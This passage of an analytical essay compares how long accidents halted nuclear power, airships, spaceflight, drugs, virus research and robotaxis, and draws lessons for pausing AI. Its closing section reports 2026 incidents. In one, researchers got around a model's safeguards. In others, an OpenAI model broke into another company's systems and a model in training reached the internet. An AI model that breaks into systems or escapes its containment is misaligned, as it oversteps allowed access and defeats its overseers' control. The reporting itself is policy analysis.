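| Csereklyei | Capacity on which construction begins, 31 countries | Nothing worldwide, a large fall in the US | Roughly half as much new construction |
| Poberejsky and Gex | US reactors, compared with similar countries | About 200 missing reactors | No estimate |

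Makarin and colleagues compare each country's growth in operating reactors before and after 1986. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year. In the other 19, growth either did not change or fell by about 0.3, depending on the version of the calculation. Multiplying the smallest worldwide estimate, 0.301 reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years gives an estimated 389 unbuilt reactors.

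That total is hard to take literally because the method counts the many other changes around 1986 as effects of Chernobyl. Saudi Arabia had tripled its oil output in 1985, which lowered oil prices and made reactors less attractive. Growth in electricity consumption also slowed in rich countries.

The number of operating reactors also lags years behind companies' decisions. American reactors of that period often took a decade or more to finish, so those that opened in the mid-1980s had mostly been ordered in the early 1970s. The American total kept rising after Three Mile Island and levelled off after Chernobyl. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) takes this as a sign that the first accident had very little effect on construction. But only two American reactors were ordered in 1978, so new openings were almost certain to run out around 1990, with or without the Chernobyl accident.

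Csereklyei avoids most of this delay by counting construction starts between 1965 and 2009. Her model adjusts for each country's energy use and for how much it started building the year before. It also includes a smaller accident at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Since nobody knew how long each accident's effect had lasted, she tried every possible combination of lengths, running 30,504 regressions for each country. She kept the best-fitting combination and then pooled the countries.

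New construction after Chernobyl was about 56% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to the pooled estimate of −0.82 on a logarithmic scale (e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.44). Allowing for a steady downward trend over the whole period reduces the fall to about 42%. The estimate for Three Mile Island is −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Choosing the best of 30,504 fits can make coincidences look like findings. Csereklyei calls some of the results highly questionable, such as a lasting effect of the Swiss accident on China. Her finding about Three Mile Island also needs care, because her data leave out the reactors it most clearly affected, those that utilities abandoned during construction after the accident. Each country also counts equally, so a collapse in the United States, which had a quarter of the world's reactors in 1985, is diluted by 30 other countries. For the United States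 alone, she finds a very large effect lasting until at least 2009. But because construction starts ceased around 1979, her model cannot separate the effect of the accident from that of the earlier slump in orders.

The 72% figure probably comes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who built a database of nuclear plants and about 75 accidents between 1965 and 2000. His model, as Csereklyei describes it, estimates how likely a country is to build, and both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl have large effects in it. A country that starts one reactor would then count as much as a country that starts ten, so a 72% fall in that likelihood would not necessarily mean 72% fewer reactors. Construction starts worldwide had also dropped sharply in 1977, before either accident. In *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), Fuhrmann thought it might be premature to conclude that Fukushima would greatly reduce nuclear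 building.

Poberejsky and Gex use synthetic control, combining data from other countries into an artificial United States that matches the real one up to 1979. They treat any later gap between the two as the effect of the accident. The 200 reactors they estimate the accident prevented would have roughly tripled the American fleet. The estimate is fair only if nothing else set the United States apart after 1979, but its reactor orders had already collapsed and it had plenty of cheap coal.

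Three Mile Island probably led to the cancellation of many American reactors that were already in financial trouble, and had little effect elsewhere. Chernobyl had a larger and wider effect, especially in Europe, though the size of that effect is very uncertain.

New reactors kept opening after Chernobyl, but more slowly. The Guardian (2016) reported that 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the accident, about 13 a year, and 194 in the three decades after it, about 6.5 a year. If the whole drop was due to Chernobyl, the share of normal progress that continued, called r in the delay formula, was about 0.5. Thirty years at half speed is a delay of about 15 years. The world had 420 working reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, a history published by Ohio State University.

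### How rival industries used Chernobyl

Coal and oil companies had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s, and Makarin and colleagues argue that Chernobyl made their opposition much more effective.

They examined political donations by American companies from 1979 to 2014. Fossil fuel companies raised their donations by about 40%, relative to other companies, in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident. Over the following decade the increase was about 49%, and after Fukushima it was more than 140%. The first two results are statistically weak and come mainly from new donors rather than existing donors giving more. Fossil fuel companies may also have donated for other reasons, such as to influence taxes or clean-air laws.

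Votes in Congress are better evidence. Before Chernobyl, fossil fuel money did not make a member less likely to support nuclear power. Afterwards, the same member was more likely to vote against it when they had received more of this money, especially on close votes. But Congress as a whole did not clearly turn against nuclear power. Members cast pro-nuclear votes 35% of the time before Chernobyl and 40% afterwards, though on different bills.

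Newspapers show a similar pattern. Makarin and colleagues collected the three largest dailies in each state for the six months before and after the accident. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, but papers that already relied more on their advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles. Doubling the companies' share of a paper's advertising was associated with an increase of over 20% in these articles.

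In Britain, the miners' union had just lost a bitter year-long strike against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, each of these MPs gave about three more anti-nuclear speeches every two years than other MPs did. The average MP gave roughly one every four years. General concern for safety probably doesn't explain the difference, because the mining-sponsored MPs did not talk more about health or clean air, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar change. The rise began in 1987, a general election year, rather than straight after the accident. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so it is hard to say whether the speeches had any effect.

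These findings fit the idea that people with a proposal ready take full advantage of a focusing event. The coal and oil companies also stayed interested for years after newspaper coverage had faded, and a technology that takes years to build is vulnerable to opponents who persist that long.

### Countries that stopped and countries that went on

France had 43 reactors in 1985, more than any country except the United States. It did not abandon them after Chernobyl, but it started fewer new ones. In Csereklyei's model, this slowdown counts as an effect of the accident. But France had already built most of the reactors it needed. They supplied about two-thirds of its electricity and sometimes ran below full power because there were no buyers for the extra electricity.

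Mattsson (2014), an undergraduate thesis comparing six countries, argues that accidents do lasting damage to nuclear power where political parties come to disagree about it. Germany had a Green party that opposed reactors and could join coalitions. Its governments decided on a phase-out in 2000, reversed it, and restored it after Fukushima. France had few fuels of its own and a centralised government that gave opponents fewer chances to influence policy. Qian (2023) similarly reports that, among democracies, nuclear growth slowed more in those with large fossil fuel reserves.

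Being close to Chernobyl mattered less than one might expect, because voters and governments found it harder to replace nuclear power than to promise to close reactors. In Sweden, Mehic (2020) found that areas with more Chernobyl fallout gave more votes to the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. But the Swedish government did not speed up the phase-out it had promised after Three Mile Island, and about two-thirds of the country's reactors were still running at the end of 2010, the deadline for closing them all. Ukraine itself eventually got more than half its electricity from nuclear plants, as the Kennan Institute notes.

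China expanded nuclear power the most. In Csereklyei's best-fitting model, Chernobyl's negative effect ended in 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, and she finds no negative effect in Japan. After Fukushima, China reviewed its reactors' safety and kept building. About half the reactors started between 2008 and 2016 were Chinese.

China also builds reactors much more cheaply. Makarin and colleagues estimate that its recent ones cost about $2 billion each and took four to six years to build. The expected cost of two reactors in Georgia, the first new ones in the United States in decades, rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and the project survived only because the federal government promised financial support. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) suggests that the gap between East Asia and the West comes partly from differences in local governments'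 power to delay projects.

Nuclear power is coming back, partly because AI companies want electricity. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, and Amazon is backing small new reactors that should supply over 5 gigawatts by 2039 (Pendleton, *New Nuclear*). Federal money is supporting the Three Mile Island restart, which involves the reactor that did not melt. President Trump has also ordered a large part of reactor licensing to move from the independent nuclear regulator to the Department of Energy. Just Security, a law and policy site, says this could recreate the conflict of interest that the regulator was set up to end.

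The American nuclear revival still consists mostly of contracts. According to *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, from the American Enterprise Institute, more than 80 reactors are under construction worldwide, none of them in the United States. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* estimates that a small modular reactor takes a decade or more, while a data centre may need its electricity in three years. Even if the accidents prove to have held back American nuclear power only temporarily, they did so for more than 40 years.

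### Why the decline lasted, and what AI shares

Fear faded within a few years in many places, but reactors had meanwhile become more expensive. According to *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, each major accident brought stricter safety rules. Regulators often changed the requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Then, with few plants under way, the industry lost experienced builders, and their replacements made expensive mistakes. In the United States and Europe, the real cost of capacity rose from about $1,700 to $4,500 per kilowatt over three decades. A shock could therefore keep harming an industry long after public fear had faded.

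AI costs, by contrast, have been falling. Because algorithms keep improving, a company that paused for a year could find the same work cheaper when it resumed, provided someone had kept doing research. New safety rules could offset some of these savings, particularly if they limited experiments as well as the release of finished models. But they would have to be very demanding to make AI development more expensive every year for 30 years.

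Long timelines also helped the opponents of nuclear power. An American reactor needed six or seven years for approval and often much longer for construction, during which a new government, a lawsuit or a rule change could stop it. Local politics also mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. A company can train an AI model in months, before a legislature has finished its hearings. Data centres are more like reactors because they need land, permits, power lines and the tolerance of neighbours, so a campaign against them could slow AI even if no law mentioned AI models. But a company that loses one site can build on another, or do the same work in another country.

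Nuclear power was also fairly easy to replace. Customers could not tell electricity made with uranium from electricity made with coal, and a gas plant takes about two years to build. Building fewer reactors did harm, but the harm was spread across many people. Makarin and colleagues estimate that people lost 318 million years of life to the extra air pollution that resulted from not building reactors after Chernobyl. They warn against taking this number literally, and it depends on a doubtful estimate that 389 reactors went unbuilt. The slowdown also left democracies running older, less safe reactors past their planned retirement.

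These losses are encouraging for anyone who hopes a society could give up powerful AI. *Nuclear power*, a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, treats the industry as a valuable technology that some countries resisted, although this lost them billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. But voters rarely noticed these losses because they still had electricity. If AI training stopped, many users could similarly rely on existing models, since most people would barely miss a better chatbot they had never used. Existing models would serve a government poorly, though, if its rival kept improving its own. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security are more like France or South Korea, which lacked their own fuel and kept building nuclear plants.

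AI also has no obvious equivalent of the coal industry. Every cancelled reactor meant more business for coal companies, which were already large, organised and friendly with politicians. Unions and publishers may want to restrict AI, but few of them would profit from a halt the way coal companies did. An AI company's natural rivals are other AI companies, which would gain from an accident that ruined one competitor but lose from a law that stopped them all. After a disaster they would probably lobby, with support from some of the richest companies in the world, for rules that fell mainly on the company responsible.

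AI shares the weakness that hurt American reactors most. Both industries spend huge sums before they know how much customers will buy. By 1979, utilities had too many plants under construction, expensive debt and demand forecasts that were proving wrong, so an accident that harmed nobody was enough to make them give up dozens of projects. The same accident ten years earlier, when borrowing was cheap and demand was growing by 6% or 7% a year, might have had much less effect. A modest AI disaster would likewise be most dangerous to developers if investors already doubted that they would get their money back.

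## How long accidents stopped other technologies

The long slump in American nuclear power is unusual. After most accidents, work on the technology stopped for weeks, months or a few years, and some disasters that killed thousands of people barely slowed the industries involved. The table compares twelve accidents and scares since 1937.

| Event | Harm | Who could order a stop | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did the field recover its pace? |
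|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindenburg* fire, 1937 | 36 deaths | German government | For good | Nothing | No, aeroplanes replaced airships |
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | 10 deaths, about 200 people paralysed | US Public Health Service | About a week nationwide | Checks on each manufacturer | Yes, within months |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | About 10,000 babies with malformations | National governments | No general stop | – | In the US, not for decades |
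| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | At least 3,800 deaths | Indian and US authorities | One plant for good, a US plant for five months | New safety equipment at the US plant | Yes |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | 7 deaths | NASA and the president | 32 months | Redesigned booster rockets | No |
| Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | 1 death | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | For good at one institute | – | Yes, after more than a decade |
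| *Columbia*, 2003 | 7 deaths | NASA and the president | 30 months | New fuel tank design, inspections in orbit | No, the shuttle retired in 2011 |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | No deaths | US government, as funder | 38 months | New review procedure | Unclear |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 death | State governments | 9 months for Uber | New software and safety rules | Yes, but Uber did not |
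| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | National aviation regulators | 20 months in the US | New software and pilot training | Air travel did, Boeing did not for years |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | 1 severe injury | California's motor vehicle department | For good at Cruise | Owner closed the service | Yes, through Waymo |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | No injuries | California's motor vehicle department | About two months, then a second stop from November | Software changes ended the first | City rides continued |

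### Airships, spacecraft and airliners

The *Hindenburg*, a German airship filled with hydrogen, burned while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Newsreels showed the fire around the world, and nobody ran a regular passenger service with large airships again. But the business was already tiny, with only one company, a German one, still carrying passengers across the Atlantic by airship. Britain had given up on airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the US Navy had lost 73 men on the *Akron* in 1933. Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939.

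German engineers knew how to prevent another fire like the Hindenburg's. In 1938 they finished a new airship that could use helium, which does not burn, but the United States controlled almost the entire supply. After Germany annexed Austria, the American interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to sell Germany any helium. The fire had stopped the airships, and American control of this scarce material kept them from returning before war and aeroplanes made them pointless.

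The Space Shuttle's two fatal accidents each killed seven people, and the stops that followed were very long for that death toll. NASA owned every shuttle, decided when they were safe to fly, and had no commercial business that would collapse during a long stop. The government also had other ways to reach orbit. After *Challenger* it moved commercial and most military satellites to ordinary rockets, and after *Columbia* Russian capsules carried crews to the International Space Station.

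The Soviet Union launched its Mir space station three weeks after the 1986 *Challenger* accident, but NASA still kept the space shuttle grounded for more than two and a half years of repairs and reviews. A long stop is therefore possible even when a rival country carries on, although the United States had by then already won the race to the Moon, the part of the contest it cared about most.

The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. After the *Challenger* accident, it never flew more than eight times in a year. The accident explains only part of the shortfall, because the shuttle also needed far more work between flights than its designers had promised.

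Airlines were keen to buy Boeing's 737 MAX, but regulators grounded it after two crashes within five months. In both, a bad sensor reading led the flight-control software to keep pushing the nose down. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and most other countries had done the same by the time the United States did on 13 March 2019. American regulators lifted their ban after 20 months, but Chinese airlines did not fly the plane again until January 2023.

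Strong demand did little to shorten the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, because regulators wanted a specific repair and were prepared to wait for it. But demand did save the plane, because airlines had thousands on order and would have waited years for the closest substitute, the Airbus A320neo. Until January 2020, Boeing kept building jets it could not yet deliver. Airlines meanwhile flew other models, and 2019 was a record year for air travel. Boeing recovered slowly. It was building 52 of the planes a month before the second crash, and in October 2025 regulators were still limiting it to 42, partly because a panel had blown off a MAX in flight in 2024.

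### Medicine and research on dangerous viruses

Thalidomide slowed drug development but didn't stop it. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness until its makers began withdrawing it in late 1961. The United States had never approved it, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Public alarm still led Congress to change American drug law in 1962, by passing a revised version of a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on and that had been largely about prices. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. This requirement had little to do with the birth defects thalidomide caused, since the drug did work as a sedative.

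Companies introduced roughly 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate that about 40 a year would still have appeared without the law, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to it. In the delay formula, that makes r, the share of normal progress that continued, about 0.4.

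There are good objections to this estimate. The number of new drugs had begun to fall around 1960, before the law, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Counting drugs also treats a slight variation on an old medicine as equal to a breakthrough, and the FDA maintained that the number of important advances had hardly changed.

In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared drug research in the United States and Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold without the American law, the law halved it. But Britain had set up its own reviews of new drugs because of thalidomide, so the comparison may leave out part of the scandal's effect. Peltzman's figure is probably too high, but the effect was probably still large.

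This slowdown lasted because each new drug became more expensive to develop, much as safety rules made reactors more expensive to build. It also caused little protest, because patients kept their existing medicines and could not miss drugs that nobody had invented.

Gene therapy had a more typical setback. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a fairly mild form of a rare liver disorder when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died in September 1999, four days after doctors gave him a virus carrying a working gene. The FDA found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules. It halted all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute, and the university then gave them up. Some other centres also suspended trials, but researchers worldwide continued to start roughly 100 new trials a year.

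The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. His death was only one reason for the delay. The viruses used in early trials delivered genes poorly, and several children in a French trial developed leukaemia from the treatment, which led the FDA to suspend more trials in 2003. The field recovered once scientists had better ways to deliver genes.

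Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, which can make it more dangerous. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Critics had worried since 2011 about experiments that helped bird flu spread between ferrets. Then, in the summer of 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody died, but the government could halt most of the research because it was paying for it.

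The pause lasted 38 months and initially covered 21 projects, although officials later exempted ten. If the exempted projects had lost no time, the average delay would have been 38 × 11/21, or about 20 months. The real average was longer because officials took time to grant the exemptions. The pause did not apply to scientists with private or foreign funding.

Even the COVID-19 pandemic brought no global ban on gain-of-function research. President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, but that was more than five years after the pandemic began and four months after a change of government, which suggests that politics mattered at least as much as the pandemic.

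Sometimes an accident leads to restrictions on an unrelated technology. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) links Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops partly to mad cow disease, which spread through ordinary cattle feed. Opposition to the crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to drop them, and national bans together created a de facto moratorium. Shoppers lost little by giving up the crops because conventional food was already available at about the same price.

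### Why Cruise closed and robotaxis spread

Robotaxis are the closest precedent for frontier AI. They depend on AI, a few rich companies develop them, and each company can change the software in its whole fleet at once. Since 2018, three shocks have each stopped a company or part of its service without stopping the industry.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Board Wants to Learn Cause of Fatal Uber Autonomous Car* (2019) calls hers the first death attributed to a self-driving vehicle. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for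 people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, spent most of the last six seconds looking down.

Uber stopped all its self-driving road tests the day after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, with Pennsylvania's approval, but only on a limited scale. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, Uber was still limiting its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. It agreed to sell the self-driving business in 2020.

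Nvidia and Toyota also paused their tests after the crash, but BMW and Waymo, Google's sister company, carried on, according to Inquirer Technology's *Race to robot cars continues after fatal crash* (2018). Waymo announced a new car with Jaguar nine days after Herzberg's death and launched a commercial taxi service that December, two weeks before Uber's cars returned to the road. Insurance Journal notes that General Motors and several others did postpone their plans for cars without steering wheels. The crash may have contributed to the delays, but the cars were also proving harder to build than their makers expected.

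No authority could have stopped all these companies at once. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reports that the federal safety regulator did not test or certify self-driving vehicles before they went on the road. Its guidance was voluntary. States could order a stop only within their borders.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise kept expanding for the next three weeks and started driverless rides in Houston, according to Michigan Public (2023). On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*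 (2023) lists misrepresenting safety information as one of the grounds. The department said Cruise had withheld footage from the night of the crash.

The order applied only to Cruise in California, and it still allowed tests with a safety driver. Cruise stopped its robotaxis in other states as well. It lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff, but by 2024 it was testing again in Dallas. General Motors kept promising for more than a year that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, 2024), but it suddenly stopped funding them in December 2024, citing the time and money needed and growing competition. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, which lost $3.48 billion in 2023 alone, according to Wessling (2024) in *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*.

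Cruise lost its permits first, but it closed because General Motors stopped funding it. General Motors had a profitable business selling ordinary cars and could do without robotaxis. Waymo had a richer parent, kept its permits and no longer had to compete with Cruise. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

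Waymo's growth suggests that closing a single company may delay an industry by only months. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in under two years, which means they doubled roughly every seven months or faster. If Cruise had been as large as Waymo and growing as fast, closing it would have halved the industry and set it back by one doubling, or about seven months. The delay would have been shorter if Waymo had picked up Cruise's customers and engineers. But rides measure how widely a technology has spread, and closing a company could do more harm to research if its engineers knew things that nobody else did.

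Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars entered construction zones. In June it recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, according to a notice from the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Freeway rides began returning in late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

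Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and Waymo's overall safety record was good. An independent study found that its cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That record did not help Waymo on the freeways, because a fault it had promised to fix had come back. A second stop over the same problem is harder to end, since regulators have less reason to believe the next promise.

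The California order led Waymo to withdraw its driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, presumably because its cars there run much the same software. But only five of its 13 operating areas had freeway rides, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The DMV could ban only the service that worried it and leave the rest of the business alone. A regulator with such precise powers can act quickly on a small problem, which makes short stops more likely and may make long, general ones less necessary.

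After the accidents involving Uber's self-driving car in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, rivals could blame the company involved. Waymo's chief executive said within days of Herzberg's death in the Uber accident that his cars would have coped. But frontier AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways. If investigators traced a disaster to a weakness that every leading model shared, those companies would find it much harder to blame one competitor.

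### Accidents that stopped very little

Lists of precedents contain too high a share of long stops, because people are more likely to remember an accident if it stopped a technology. Suppose ten of 100 serious accidents lead to a long stop. If historians of technology remember eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, long stops will make up 47% of the 17 cases they discuss, compared with 10% of all the accidents.

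The list by AI Impacts has this problem because it collects events that activists used to argue for new policies, so it is unlikely to include an accident that nobody campaigned about. The Cutter and Bhopal disasters help correct for this.

In April 1955, American researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the government licensed it the same day. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting polio in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories. Live virus had survived in some of its batches. The Public Health Service had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn and on 7 May suspended the whole national programme, but the first batches from other manufacturers were back in use about a week later. Polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

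The gas leak in Bhopal, India, was one of the worst industrial accidents in history. On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. The plant never reopened. Union Carbide stopped making the same chemical in West Virginia but resumed after five months. India and the United States passed new safety laws, and the world's chemical industry kept growing.

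Chemical companies had thousands of plants in many countries, and no government could have closed them all. Most of their customers had no reason to stop buying. The victims were also poor and far from the company's owners, which probably made it easier for everyone else to carry on. A disaster caused by AI in a poor country might likewise do little to restrict developers in California or Beijing.

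Selection bias can also work in the other direction. Nobody can list the drugs that companies never developed after 1962, and a technology that an accident ended very early may have left no record. Slowdowns are therefore easier to miss than stops. Cases like the *Hindenburg* can also mislead, because people credit the accident with ending a technology that was already failing and would have ended anyway.

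### Why some stops last longer

Accidents seem to stop a technology for a long time when one authority controls the whole activity, few organisations carry it out, customers have a ready substitute, and demand is weak.

| Activity | One authority? | Few operators? | Ready substitute? | Weak demand? | Length of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger airships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For good |
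| Space Shuttle | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 30–32 months |
| Gain-of-function research | Only for US federal money | Yes | Partly | Yes | 38 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No, but regulators acted together | Yes | Partly | No | 20 months in the US |
| Polio vaccine | Yes, in the US | Yes | No | No | About a week |
| Robotaxis | No | Yes | Yes | No | No general stop |
| Chemical industry | No | No | No | No | No general stop |

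The Space Shuttle and the polio vaccine make the most useful comparison. In both cases the US government could stop everything at once, and few organisations were involved. Yet shuttle flights stopped for more than two years, while polio vaccinations stopped for about a week. For NASA, waiting mainly meant a delayed schedule. When vaccinations stopped in 1955, the summer polio season was approaching, and the country had about 29,000 cases that year. More children would have caught polio with each month of delay, so officials had a strong reason to restart as soon as they trusted some of the manufacturers.

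Robotaxis also show why the authority to order a stop matters. Anyone who cannot get a robotaxi can take an ordinary taxi, so a general stop would have inconvenienced passengers very little. But no official could order one, and the companies that had not had an accident saw no reason to stop voluntarily. Authority seems to determine how much of an industry a stop covers, while demand and substitutes have more effect on how long it lasts and whether the industry recovers.

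Stops also end sooner when officials can identify the fault and check that it has been fixed. Boeing could change a piece of software and retrain pilots, and NASA could redesign a joint. Causes are harder to identify in AI, so a regulator that waited for proof of a repair might wait a long time.

The four conditions tend to occur together, so we can't measure how much each one matters. The 737 MAX doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it was grounded for 20 months despite strong demand and several independent regulators. Perhaps 346 deaths in two similar crashes outweighed everything else. Waiting must also have been easier because airlines could keep flying other planes.

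Frontier AI clearly meets only one of the four conditions, which is that few organisations can train the best models. No single authority licenses training in both the United States and China, existing models are only a partial substitute for better ones, and demand for better ones is strong. If the United States created a licensing authority, that authority could stop every American developer in a day, much as the Public Health Service stopped the polio vaccine. The length of the halt would depend heavily on what voters thought they were losing. In 1955, parents wanted the vaccine back before summer, but few people would be as anxious to get the next AI model.

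## What AI incidents have stopped so far

Two leading AI companies halted parts of their work a total of four times between June and October 2026. The US government ordered one halt. OpenAI chose the other three after its models got past limits it had set or showed alarming skill at cyberattack. None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone.

| When | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What continued |
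|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Researchers got around a model's safeguards | US Commerce Department | Use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | Use of Anthropic's other models |
| July | An OpenAI model broke into another company's systems | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or might reach the internet | Varied, some runs for weeks | Research without those tools |
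| August (announced) | The July break-in, and signs that a coming model was very good at hacking | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, and Anthropic's work |
| September | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |

None of these pauses came close to a halt.

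### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

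Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it also reported that CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

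The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

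This episode skipped most of the steps that usually come between an event and a restriction. The public had not noticed the problem, and Congress did not vote. Officials used an existing legal power to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. After a shock, interrupting the sale of a model may therefore require much less public support than passing a new law.

The order affected development much less, because it restricted who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others. The ban on foreign employees could have become a real obstacle if it had lasted, because companies now use their best models for research and many AI researchers are not American. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".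 That is plausible, since no company knows how to make safeguards that nobody can get around. Even then, training could have continued as long as investors were willing to pay for models that companies could not sell.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, it emerged that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or had tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

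On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that another coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skill in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that staff were slowing down testing while they improved security. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tests and training runs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computer systems.

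Anthropic did not join in. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that an Anthropic blog post in June had called for a global pause in AI development. Wanting everyone to stop is consistent with refusing to stop alone, but the episode shows how hard it is for one developer's caution to spread. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, later talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

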